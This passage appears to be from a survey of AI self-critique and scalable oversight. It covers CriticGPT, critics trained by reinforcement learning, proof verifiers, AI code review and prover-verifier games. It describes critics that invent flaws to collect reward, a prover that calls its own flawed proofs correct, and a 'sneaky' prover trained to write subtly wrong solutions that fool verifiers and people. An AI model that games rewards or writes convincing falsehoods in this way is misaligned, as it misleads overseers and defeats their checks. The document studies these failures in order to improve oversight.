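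Silent recovery might have occurred because the models had memorised the answers, or because they ignored the working and solved each problem again. Phan and colleagues tested the first explanation with new problems and the second by hiding the question, and silent recovery persisted in both tests. They also found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished silent recoveries from ordinary correct answers. When they strengthened this pattern, the models became better at identifying errors. This suggests that some of what a model detects but does not write down can be accessed by other means.

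However, the models rarely recovered from errors they made themselves. The smallest R1 model made errors in its working on 17.5% of the unaltered school-level problems, and reached a correct final answer in only about one in nine of those cases. The other models recovered even less often. A model that can add 3 and 4 has the skill to catch a planted "6", but it may lack the skill that would have prevented its own mistake. Researchers use planted errors because they know where the errors are, but these tests can overstate how well models critique their own work.

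### Informing a person or revising the answer

When a model corrects a flaw in its answer without mentioning it, the user gets a better answer but a reviewer learns nothing about the flaw. Many uses of self-critique have the same limitation, because the model criticises its answer only to rewrite it.

The best-known example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers write a short list of principles. The model answers a request designed to draw out a harmful reply, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a later stage, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and these choices replace human ratings of harmlessness in reinforcement learning. The method doesn't require anyone to read or confirm the critiques.

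A critique doesn't have to be accurate to help a model improve its answer. Anthropic's researchers found that critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewritten answers were still generally less harmful. Larger models did about as well when asked to rewrite without a critique. Saunders and colleagues found that, for summaries, rewriting from a critique beat rewriting without one only when the model first chose the best of several critiques. Writing eight direct rewrites and keeping the best may have worked even better.

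When answers are clearly right or wrong, successful revision is better evidence of a good critique. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes a critic that learns first to detect errors and then to make suggestions that help another model correct them. Evaluators reviewed 600 critiques that had led the other model to correct a wrong answer. They found the critic's verdict correct in 96% and rated 93% as high quality. But this sample contains only successes, so it does not show how often the critic missed an error or raised a false alarm.

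Errors in a model's critique have different effects depending on whether the critique goes to a person or straight into a rewrite. A person can reject a false objection, and a true one improves the rating that trains the model. Rewriting can improve the model's answers, but it does not make people better at judging them. A false objection can also make the rewritten answer worse without anyone noticing, and any flaw the model fails to detect remains.

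### Shared blind spots

One objection to self-critique is that a model may miss the same flaws in review that it missed in writing. If it overlooked equal timestamps when it wrote the program that merges customer records, it may overlook them again when it checks the program.

Capable models make mistakes of this kind. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from their own work at the research group Epoch AI. In a small experiment on other models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

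*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models treat the same error in their own text and in someone else's. The "blind spot" is roughly the share of errors that a model can correct for a user but doesn't correct in its own output. It was 41% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) takes this to mean that models have the ability to correct themselves, but that it is suppressed while they are writing.

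That is fairly good news for oversight, because developers can give a critic the finished answer as a document and ask for flaws, rather than have it continue its own text. But this may not remove the problem. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), models reviewed finished reasoning about sound recordings, and only two critics did better on their own reasoning than on other models'. Some of the strongest critics overall were markedly worse on their own reasoning.

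The difference matters when a reviewer trusts a program because the critic found no bug in it. If half of all programs contain a serious bug, and a critic catches 80% of those and raises no false alarms, a program it passes has a one in six chance of containing a serious bug. If the same critic catches only 50% of the bugs in its own programs, the chance is one in three. A developer who tested the critic only on other models' work would estimate this risk at half its true value.

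The usual reply is that recognising an error can be easier than avoiding it. A model writes its answer a word at a time, while a critic can read the whole answer and concentrate on one line. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes two reasons why checking may be easier, besides the computational advantage seen in logic puzzles. The first is that telling true statements from false ones may take less learning than producing the true one. The second is that people can recognise great prose that they could never write. Similarly, language models have preferred stronger models' outputs to their own without being able to match them.

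The positive generator-critique gaps that Saunders and colleagues measured support the reply, since a model would gain nothing from using critiques to choose among its answers if the critic had all the same blind spots. The gaps don't show that the critic finds every kind of flaw. The reply is most convincing for slips. A model that forgot about equal timestamps while working on other parts of the program may well notice them on a second reading. But if it has learned something false about how a library function treats equal timestamps, it will probably repeat the mistake in its review.

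Using a different model as the critic would help if the two models made different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far this is true. Simply counting agreements would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions whether or not their errors are related. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree in being right or wrong on 82% of questions by chance. The researchers therefore used this formula:

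similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agreed on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. Unrelated models score 0. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Earlier studies cited by Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favour their own outputs. If a critic has the same bias, it will object too little to its own answers. To see whether the bias extends to similar models, Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of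 the questions (51% against 41%). The preference weakened but remained after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. Preventing a model from judging itself is therefore not enough to remove the bias.

They also compared 130 models, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more their errors coincided. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing the models' architecture might not be enough to make their errors differ. These correlations come from multiple-choice tests on models that are now old, and do not measure how well one model criticises another's long answer. But if the trend has continued, then as models improve, a critic from another developer will become more likely to miss the same errors as the model it checks, and people will find it harder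 to notice what both have missed.

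## Training critics to find errors in code and proofs

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained their critic only to imitate critiques written by contractors. Reinforcement learning can improve a critic beyond imitation, but it requires people to judge which of several critiques is better. When the answer is a program, a rater can often check a single objection by running the program. But to judge a whole critique, the rater also has to know what it missed, and nobody has a complete list of the program's flaws.

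### CriticGPT and planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic for computer code that OpenAI's researchers built on a GPT-4 model. To train it, they had people insert flaws into code. The model is long out of date, but its training shows clearly how a critic can learn from people who don't know every flaw.

1. A contractor took a program that ChatGPT had written, added a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had just caught it in code review.
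2. The contractor ran an existing critic on the altered program three times, to check that it missed the bug at least once. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly.
3. The same contractor compared four critiques of the program, three by models and one made from their own description. They marked each from one to seven on several points, including whether it named the planted bug, missed other serious problems, or contained trivial or invented ones. They also gave an overall mark.
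4. The researchers fitted a reward model to predict the overall rankings.
5. They trained the critic by reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The check in the second step made the bugs noticeably harder to find. If every critique names the planted bug, the contractor can rank the critiques only on lesser points such as style. The researchers also replaced the critic used for this check twice during the project, so that the bugs stayed hard to find as the critics improved.

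Contractors rank critiques more reliably when they know about one bug, because they can check whether each critique mentions it. Two contractors agreed far more often on whether a critique mentioned the bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. They also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better overall when they had a description of a known bug. They often disagreed about critiques of unaltered programs. Some of these critiques made obscure claims that contractors struggled to check, and many of the programs had no serious flaw, so the critic learned little from each comparison. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests, probably because inconsistent rankings produced a worse reward model.

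A drawback of this method is that the critic learns to look for the kinds of bugs that contractors plant. McAleese and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning, CriticGPT did not mention many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The planted bugs were also more severe on average than those people had caught in code written by ChatGPT.

### Missed bugs against invented ones

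In one test, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open files only inside a directory called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out a real security hole, which was that a user could get round this check with a similarly named directory, such as "/safedir2". Its other comments on the same program exaggerated minor issues. On a program for encrypting text, it reported at least one bug that did not exist.

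A critic that makes more claims will catch more real bugs and will also invent more. Two measures describe the trade-off. Recall is the share of real bugs that the critic reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real. McAleese and colleagues used a search to adjust the balance without retraining the critic. The search makes the critic begin each comment by quoting, or highlighting, a passage of the program. It generates four versions of the first comment, keeps the two critiques with the highest reward scores, and extends each in four ways. After four rounds it has produced 28 critiques (4 + 8 + 8 + 8), and it picks the one with the highest value of:

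reward score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

In an invented example, a short critique has a reward score of 1.0 and two highlights, and a long one has a score of 0.4 and five highlights. With a length modifier of 0.1, the short critique ranks higher, at 1.2 to 0.9. With a modifier of 0.3, the long one ranks higher, at 1.9 to 1.6. The reward score still matters at the higher setting, because a critique full of doubtful claims would score too low for extra highlights to make up the difference. The researchers tried four settings, which gave between two and five highlights on average, and used the setting that averaged four for most of their results.

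The researchers did not know which setting would be best for RLHF, because finding out would have required collecting ratings and training a separate model at each setting, which was too expensive. Raters reward bad programs when they miss bugs and penalise good ones when they believe in invented bugs. Which error does more damage depends on how often raters can recognise a false objection.

### Person, critic and team

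McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, the programming language used, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For naturally occurring errors in ChatGPT's code, other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 63% of comparisons. For planted bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught far more of the bugs. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The researchers expected that some people could still outperform CriticGPT.

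Larger models also caught more planted bugs. The researchers extended that trend to estimate that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much computing power in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, to match CriticGPT used without the search. They call this extrapolation naive, and it applies only to the kind of bug CriticGPT was trained on.

CriticGPT was also useful outside code. The researchers ran it on a large set of ChatGPT's training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, or hundreds of answers, the reviewer agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Part of this difference may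 be because the critic picked out worse answers. That selection would still help developers find bad training data, but it would make the difference weaker evidence of how much a critique improves a person's judgement.

In another test, contractors began with CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. Raters then judged whether the critiques missed any serious problem and how often they contained invented bugs or trivial complaints.

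| | Serious problems covered | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | More | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |

Contractors working with the critic caught no more bugs than the critic alone, but for a given level of coverage they made fewer false claims than it did at any search setting. This fits with how they worked, since they mainly filtered the critic's comments, often deleting them and less often adding their own. The filtering was imperfect, and according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), trainers sometimes made rating mistakes after seeing an invented bug. Raters preferred critiques written with the critic's help to those of an unassisted person about 60% of the time.

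McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques help people rate code more accurately, which the results above don't measure. They used hard competition problems, where a set of tests showed which programs worked. Contractors saw one program that passed and one that failed, each with a critique, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. The critiques made no significant difference to their accuracy. The researchers suspected this was because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve each problem, while the critic had only one attempt to find the bug. The result seriously limits the case for CriticGPT, because people most need help with problems this hard. The researchers also didn't test whether training a code-writing model on critique-assisted ratings would improve it. Most of the programs were short, with bugs that a critic could point out in one place.

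### Rewarding the critic when the revision works

Contractors are slow and expensive, and many later projects have removed them from the training loop. If a second model rewrites the answer using the critique, the critic's reward can depend on whether the new answer is right. Training the critic then requires only a way to check the final result, rather than a list of flaws.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for programming problems that came with tests. The critic writes a group of critiques of the same faulty program, another model revises the program once for each critique, and a revision scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. Each critique's training signal is then:

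(its score − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

If two of eight critiques lead to a working program, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two successful critiques get a signal of about +1.73 and the other six get about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every signal is zero, so the critic learns only from programs where some critiques succeed and others fail.

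On a set of hard competition problems, a Qwen model solved 7.9% without help, 8.4% after an untrained copy of itself criticised its programs, and 11.8% after the trained critic did. With the trained critic, it fixed a wrong answer on 4.7% of the problems and spoiled a correct one on 0.9%, compared with 2.3% and 1.8% with the untrained copy. After five rounds of revision with the trained critic, it solved 16.2%. The trained critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the competition problems, but the untrained critic helped GPT-4o more on a second set.

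This reward can lead a critic to approve wrong answers or reject right ones. In *Critique-RL*, researchers trained a critic on school mathematics problems. When they rewarded it only for a correct final answer, it became too cautious and tended to discourage changes. About two thirds of the first answers were already right, so a critic could do fairly well by approving everything. When they gave most of the reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one, the critic became too aggressive and led the other model to abandon correct answers. In both cases, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, but worse at judging the other kind.

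The remedy was to train the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic is rewarded only for judging correctly whether the original answer is right. In the second, it is also rewarded when the revision is right. A smaller reward for correct judgments and a penalty for drifting from the first-stage model preserve what it has already learned. On a standard set of mathematics problems, a small Qwen model scored 45.7% alone, 53.9% with a critic trained by Xie and colleagues' method, and 58.4% with the two-stage critic. The two-stage critic's judgments were right 85% of the time, compared with 71% for the other critic. *ReCrit* (2026) addresses the same weakness in training the model that answers. A reward for the final answer is the same whether the model corrected a mistake or was right all along, so *ReCrit* instead rewards the change from the first answer to the second.

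Tests and answer keys do not exist for most essays or policy plans. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three ways of using a judge model instead. The judge can score only the critique, on qualities such as whether it is specific and important. It can compare the answers before and after revision without seeing the critique, so a false critique earns full marks if the revision happens to be better. Or it can read the critique and both answers, and check whether the critique named a real weakness that the revision fixed. The third method rules out more ways of earning an undeserved reward, but all three depend on a judge that may have blind spots.

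Even where good tests exist, rewarding a critic for improving another model's revisions favours critiques that help that model, but those critiques may not help a person. For example, a critic could earn the reward by supplying a replacement for a faulty line of code without explaining what was wrong with it.

### Penalising invented flaws in proofs

A mathematical proof is an intermediate case. It has no tests to run unless someone translates it into a formal language, but experts mostly agree on whether it is sound. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic for proofs, which they call a verifier. The Chinese company DeepSeek had experts mark model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier lists a proof's problems and predicts the mark. At first its reward was:

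1 − |predicted mark − expert's mark|

This meant that if an expert had marked a proof 0, the verifier could predict 0, list problems that did not exist, and still earn the full reward. A reader who relied on its list would look for the error in the wrong place.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole by training a second critic, the meta-verifier, to judge the verifier's reports. Experts scored a set of reports on whether the listed problems were real and justified the predicted mark, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those scores. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct prediction supported by invented flaws now earned nothing. The reports' average quality, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted marks stayed as accurate as before. The true improvement may be smaller, because the verifier had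 been trained to raise that same score.

The team next used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. When asked to write and assess a proof in one response, this model tended to call its work correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on an honest assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof and accurately describes its flaws earns 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect earns nothing. The model earns the most by finding and fixing problems before it answers.

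As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for experts to find, so the team automated the marking. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every problem it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest mark, the proof got that mark. If no real problem turned up in any attempt, the proof got a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This process replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its marks agreed well with the experts' marks.

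The finished model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts confirmed the results. It accepted a proof with high confidence only after 64 checks found no errors. If a verifier has a 10% chance of detecting a certain flaw on each check, and the checks are independent, it will miss the flaw in all 64 about once in 850 cases (0.9^64). Repeated checks do not help with a flaw that the verifier can never detect.

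### Critiques of critiques

DeepSeek's automatic marking relies on the assumption that checking a reported problem is easier than finding one. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this assumption with people and asked whether it also holds for critiques of critiques, and so on. If it does, a person who can't judge an answer might be able to judge a critique of it, or a critique of that critique.

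In one study, 32 graduates answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. Some answered directly. Others saw two people's answers, wrote a critique comparing them, and then gave their own answer. For second-level critiques, participants also saw two of these critiques before answering. On mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83% with critiques and 91% with second-level critiques.

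Much of this gain could come from having more people work on each question, since a second-level critique draws on five contributions. Wen and colleagues therefore compared second-level critiques with majority votes that took about the same total effort.

| Accuracy (%) | One answer | Vote among five answers | Vote among critiques | One second-level critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
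| Mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service test | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

The second level, criticising critiques, did at least as well as voting in every subject. But each subject had only 64 questions, so one question accounts for about 1.6 points, and the lead over a vote among critiques was always less than three questions. This extra benefit was small and may be partly chance. The evidence that critiques themselves helped is stronger.

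The same people then judged answers and critiques by Qwen models, on questions where the models did better than they did. On hard mathematics, people scored 44% alone and the larger model scored 63%. People who judged the model's answers scored 69%, those who judged its critiques scored 70%, and those who judged critiques of those critiques scored 66%. Scores were lower at the third level than at the second in three of the four combinations of subject and model. Each higher level gives people an easier text to assess, but makes them depend more on models having raised the right points at the levels below.

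Models were poor at this task. When Qwen2.5-14B saw one right and one wrong answer, its critique reached the right answer 56% of the time, little better than chance. When both answers were wrong, its critique reached the right answer in about 1% of cases. These models had not been trained specifically for this task, and results from DeepSeek's meta-verifier suggest that training can make a large difference, at least in mathematics.

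### AI code review in use

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the trained critic that reviews code in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. By October 2025, the critic was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Unlike CriticGPT, which saw only a question and an answer, it can search the whole codebase and run programs. This access helped it catch more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

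OpenAI chose to let this reviewer miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues judge a comment's value by the following rule:

chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment takes five minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another ten. If the bug would take an hour to fix later, the comment is worth making when it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would take only six minutes to fix, the chance has to be above about 94%. During training, by contrast, a false alarm wastes nobody's time, so OpenAI uses automated checks that catch as many mistakes as possible. This partly answers the question CriticGPT's developers left open, because the right balance between catching mistakes and avoiding false alarms depends on who or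 what receives the critique.

Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments. The figure was 53% for changes written by people and 46% for those written entirely by Codex, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on Codex's work. But when they limited how long the reviewer could think, its ability to find known bugs declined faster on Codex's code than on people's. This could be because a model has trouble seeing its own mistakes, or because Codex's bugs are harder to find. The test could not measure how many bugs the reviewer and people had both missed.

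Other reported acceptance rates are higher, partly because they measure something different. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied about 54,700 comments by AI reviewers on open-source Python projects and classed 71% as useful. The study usually counted a comment as useful if a person had marked the discussion as resolved, which takes one click and doesn't require fixing the code. An earlier study it cites found that 60–70% of such comments were unresolved. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) mentions that 73.8% of comments were resolved at the manufacturer Beko, but warns that closing a discussion, applying a suggested edit and fixing the problem are different outcomes. Cynthia and colleagues also read a sample of discussions that had stayed open and found that the most common reasons were that the suggestion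 was wrong or that the programmer had written the code that way on purpose.

Acceptance rates also don't account for bugs the reviewer never mentions. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that their most frequent complaint was incompleteness, which 54% reported in at least half of cases. Many teams use several AI reviewers or run several passes, but some developers noticed that these caught the same issues.

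Some tools also critique code before a person sees it, such as Google's programming agent Jules, which has a built-in critic that reviews each change before the user does (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025, *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally*). Meanwhile, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that people are commenting less on code in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, people left 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had left on all changes in early 2024. On changes with no trace of AI use, the figure was 46%. Reviewers may have less to add once an AI reviewer has commented, so the number of comments is only a rough measure of attention. But human attention helped in the CriticGPT experiment, where the teams made fewer false claims than the critic because people read its comments and deleted the bad ones.

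## Training solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can train the model that writes solutions to make them easier to check, instead of adding a critic. This may be necessary because ordinary training can make solutions harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible.

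### Legibility and checkability

Legibility is how well people can tell from a solution whether it is correct. A legible solution doesn't have to describe how the model found the answer. For example, a student can guess the answer to an equation and then prove that the guess is right. A teacher can check the proof without knowing that the student guessed.

Measuring legibility takes many human judgements, so Kirchner and colleagues train for a formal counterpart, checkability. A prover model writes solutions, and a verifier model, usually much smaller, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Checkability combines two properties.

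- Completeness: the prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts all its solutions.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

In symbols, let h(x) be the prover's solution to problem x. Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z has the right final answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. Then:

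completeness: for every x, c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1

soundness: for every prover s of the same kind and every x, if c(x, s(x)) = 0 then v(x, s(x)) = 0

Either property is easy to get without the other. A verifier that accepts everything gives completeness if the prover is always right, and a verifier that rejects everything is sound. "The same kind" means models of the same size and design, trained by the same methods. The restriction makes sense because developers want to know whether they can trust answers from a particular class of models.

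No real pair of models fully meets these definitions. In practice, Kirchner and colleagues require that the prover is usually right, that the verifier accepts most of the prover's correct solutions, and that provers with limited training in deception rarely fool the verifier. They judge correctness by the final answer alone, so a solution that reaches the right number by faulty steps counts as correct.

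### The first prover-verifier games

The idea comes from interactive proofs, where mathematicians design the questions that the verifier asks the prover. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lets two neural networks learn the whole exchange. The verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that answer is wrong. This reward favors helping the verifier when the true answer is "yes" and misleading it when the true answer is "no", so the verifier benefits from the prover's messages only if it learns to check them.

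Whether this works in theory depends on which player commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues worked out which versions of the game have good equilibria, where an equilibrium is a state in which neither player would gain by changing its strategy.

- If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit any clue in its messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing.
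- If the verifier already knows the problem when it chooses a strategy, it can adopt the rule "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that problem, and never learn to check anything.
- If both commit at once, before they see the problem, a sound way of checking is stable. But it is also stable for the verifier to ignore the prover.
- If the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem, every equilibrium is complete and sound.

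In one experiment, a grid of 100 red and blue squares contained a small plus sign, and the verifier had to name the sign's colour while looking at only part of the grid. The prover learned to send the sign's coordinates when the answer was "yes". When the answer was "no", it sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier looked there and rejected it.

High accuracy in training would not prove that the verifier was checking the prover's work, since it might have learned to spot some habit that revealed when the prover was defending a false claim. To test this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier still rejected the false claims. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim, so it had learned to accept true claims (completeness) but not to reject false ones (soundness).

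Later researchers have extended the theory. Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) put several such games into one framework and tested them on a graph puzzle and on checking code with language models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly used these games for training, to make a model's later outputs easier to check. An exception is Self-Proving Models, a method in which a hand-designed verifier questions the model about each answer at the time of use.

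### Training one prover in two roles

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to written solutions. Their prover has to choose from many possible answers, and it plays two roles. It tries to convince the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect ones in the sneaky role. Training goes in rounds.

1. The researchers divide a set of problems with known answers into two halves, one for each model.
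2. They train the verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so that it learns to score the correct ones higher.
3. They train the prover by reinforcement learning. A prompt tells it which role to play.
4. They stop when the sneaky role's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful role's correct ones.
5. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their original state, and return to the second step.

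Only the verifier's training data changes between rounds. The same model plays both the helper and the deceiver, so the deceiver is about as capable as the helper, which matches the definition of soundness.

The reward in the third step depends on how a solution's score compares with the scores of others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Subtracting the average, 0.5, gives centred scores of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. A solution with an above-average score gets its centred score as the reward if it suits the role, and the negative of that score if it doesn't. Every solution with a below-average score gets −1.

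| Verifier's score | Centred score | Final answer | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | Wrong | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Correct | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | Either | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1.5 | Either | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a wrong solution that the verifier finds very convincing gets the lowest reward. But a wrong solution sometimes gets a higher reward than a correct one if the verifier finds it more convincing. For example, a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing loses 1, while a wrong one with a centred score of 0.5 would lose only 0.5.

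The researchers chose this reward after comparing it with one that put correctness first. Under that alternative, the two roles soon developed different styles, and even a very small model could identify which role had written a solution. Most helpful solutions were right and most sneaky ones were wrong, so a verifier could do well by recognising the style without checking the mathematics. Anil and colleagues tested for this weakness by freezing the verifier. With the reward in the table, the roles were easy to tell apart in the first round, but by the last round the small model did little better than chance.

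### What the equilibrium theorem shows

Kirchner and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of this game, a verifier and a helpful prover belong to an equilibrium exactly when they are complete and sound. In this version, the verifier commits to a way of scoring, and the prover then makes its best response in each role. The prover gets a higher reward for any solution that suits its role than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that suit the role, it gets more for those that are more convincing.

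The reasoning resembles the usual argument for adversarial testing. The situation is unstable if the verifier gives some wrong solution a score above zero, because the sneaky prover would gain by writing that solution, and a better verifier could avoid the resulting error. It is also unstable if the helpful prover gets a problem wrong, because that prover would gain by switching to any correct solution.

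Training real language models violates several of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem allows the prover to be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem, but language models choose their words partly at random and can learn only some of those rules. Training may never reach an equilibrium, and the researchers expect at best an approximate, local one. The reward in the table also violates the assumption that solutions suited to the prover's role always earn more.

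The proof also assumes that some verifier scores every solution perfectly, and this assumption matters more for oversight. A verifier that good could judge an unreadable solution as easily as a clear one, so training would not push the prover to write clearly. Any pressure towards clarity must come from the verifier's weakness, which the theorem leaves out. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether a weak verifier makes solutions clearer to people.

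### Tests on school mathematics

The problems were the kind a child might get for homework, such as how much it costs to paint three rooms. To see whether people could follow the solutions, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each one, without paper or a calculator. The contractors saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions and made 15,983 judgements in total. The researchers left out problems where the sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, which was about a third of the problems in each round.

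When the prover trained only for correct answers, contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions as training went on. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where users most need a check. After checkability training, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as they had judged the model's solutions before any reinforcement learning. Those early solutions were already fairly clear because the model had learned from human-written mathematics. Checkability training preserved that clarity while the model became much more accurate.

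However, the model ended up less accurate than the one trained for correctness alone, a loss called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the two accuracies at about 60% and 80%. At that rate, a developer would give up one correct answer in four to make the rest easier to check.

The experiment may overstate the tax. The helpful role's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the same model was also learning to be wrong in the sneaky role. The prover also had to find and explain the answer in the same text, without working in rough notes first. Kirchner and colleagues didn't compare checkability training with stopping the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow, because they knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point. Without that comparison,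 we don't know how much better checkability training is than simply training less.

### Solutions that try to mislead

The main human test used only solutions intended to be correct. It shows that people got better at noticing honest mistakes. The evidence on deliberate deception, which is what soundness concerns, is much weaker.

The sneaky role's solutions became subtler. In an early round, one wrong solution that scored well was supposed to work out how many glasses of lemonade a seller had left, but it discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's relatives. A solution from a later round dealt with two flatmates who have to paint 1,150 square feet and share the cost, with each gallon covering 400 square feet. It gave 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which led to four gallons instead of three and a share of $100 instead of $75 for each flatmate. Every other step was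 right. GPT-4's grades for each part of the solutions showed the same trend. The average part became more valid from round to round, while the worst part stayed very poor.

Kirchner and colleagues also report that people judged the sneaky solutions less accurately in later rounds. They admit that this result comes from a flawed pilot study with only ten contractors, who had one minute per solution. The contractors worked through the rounds in order over about a month, so their accuracy in later rounds may have risen with practice or fallen with tiredness. The study can't separate these effects from the effect of the solutions becoming subtler.

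Even if the decline is real, the training might have left people harder or easier to fool than they would have been without it. To find out, researchers would need to compare sneaky solutions from a checkability-trained model with those from an equally capable model trained some other way. The training also leaves developers with a model skilled at writing subtly wrong solutions, which Kirchner and colleagues suggest using to produce practice material for critics. Contractors did this job for CriticGPT by planting bugs in code.

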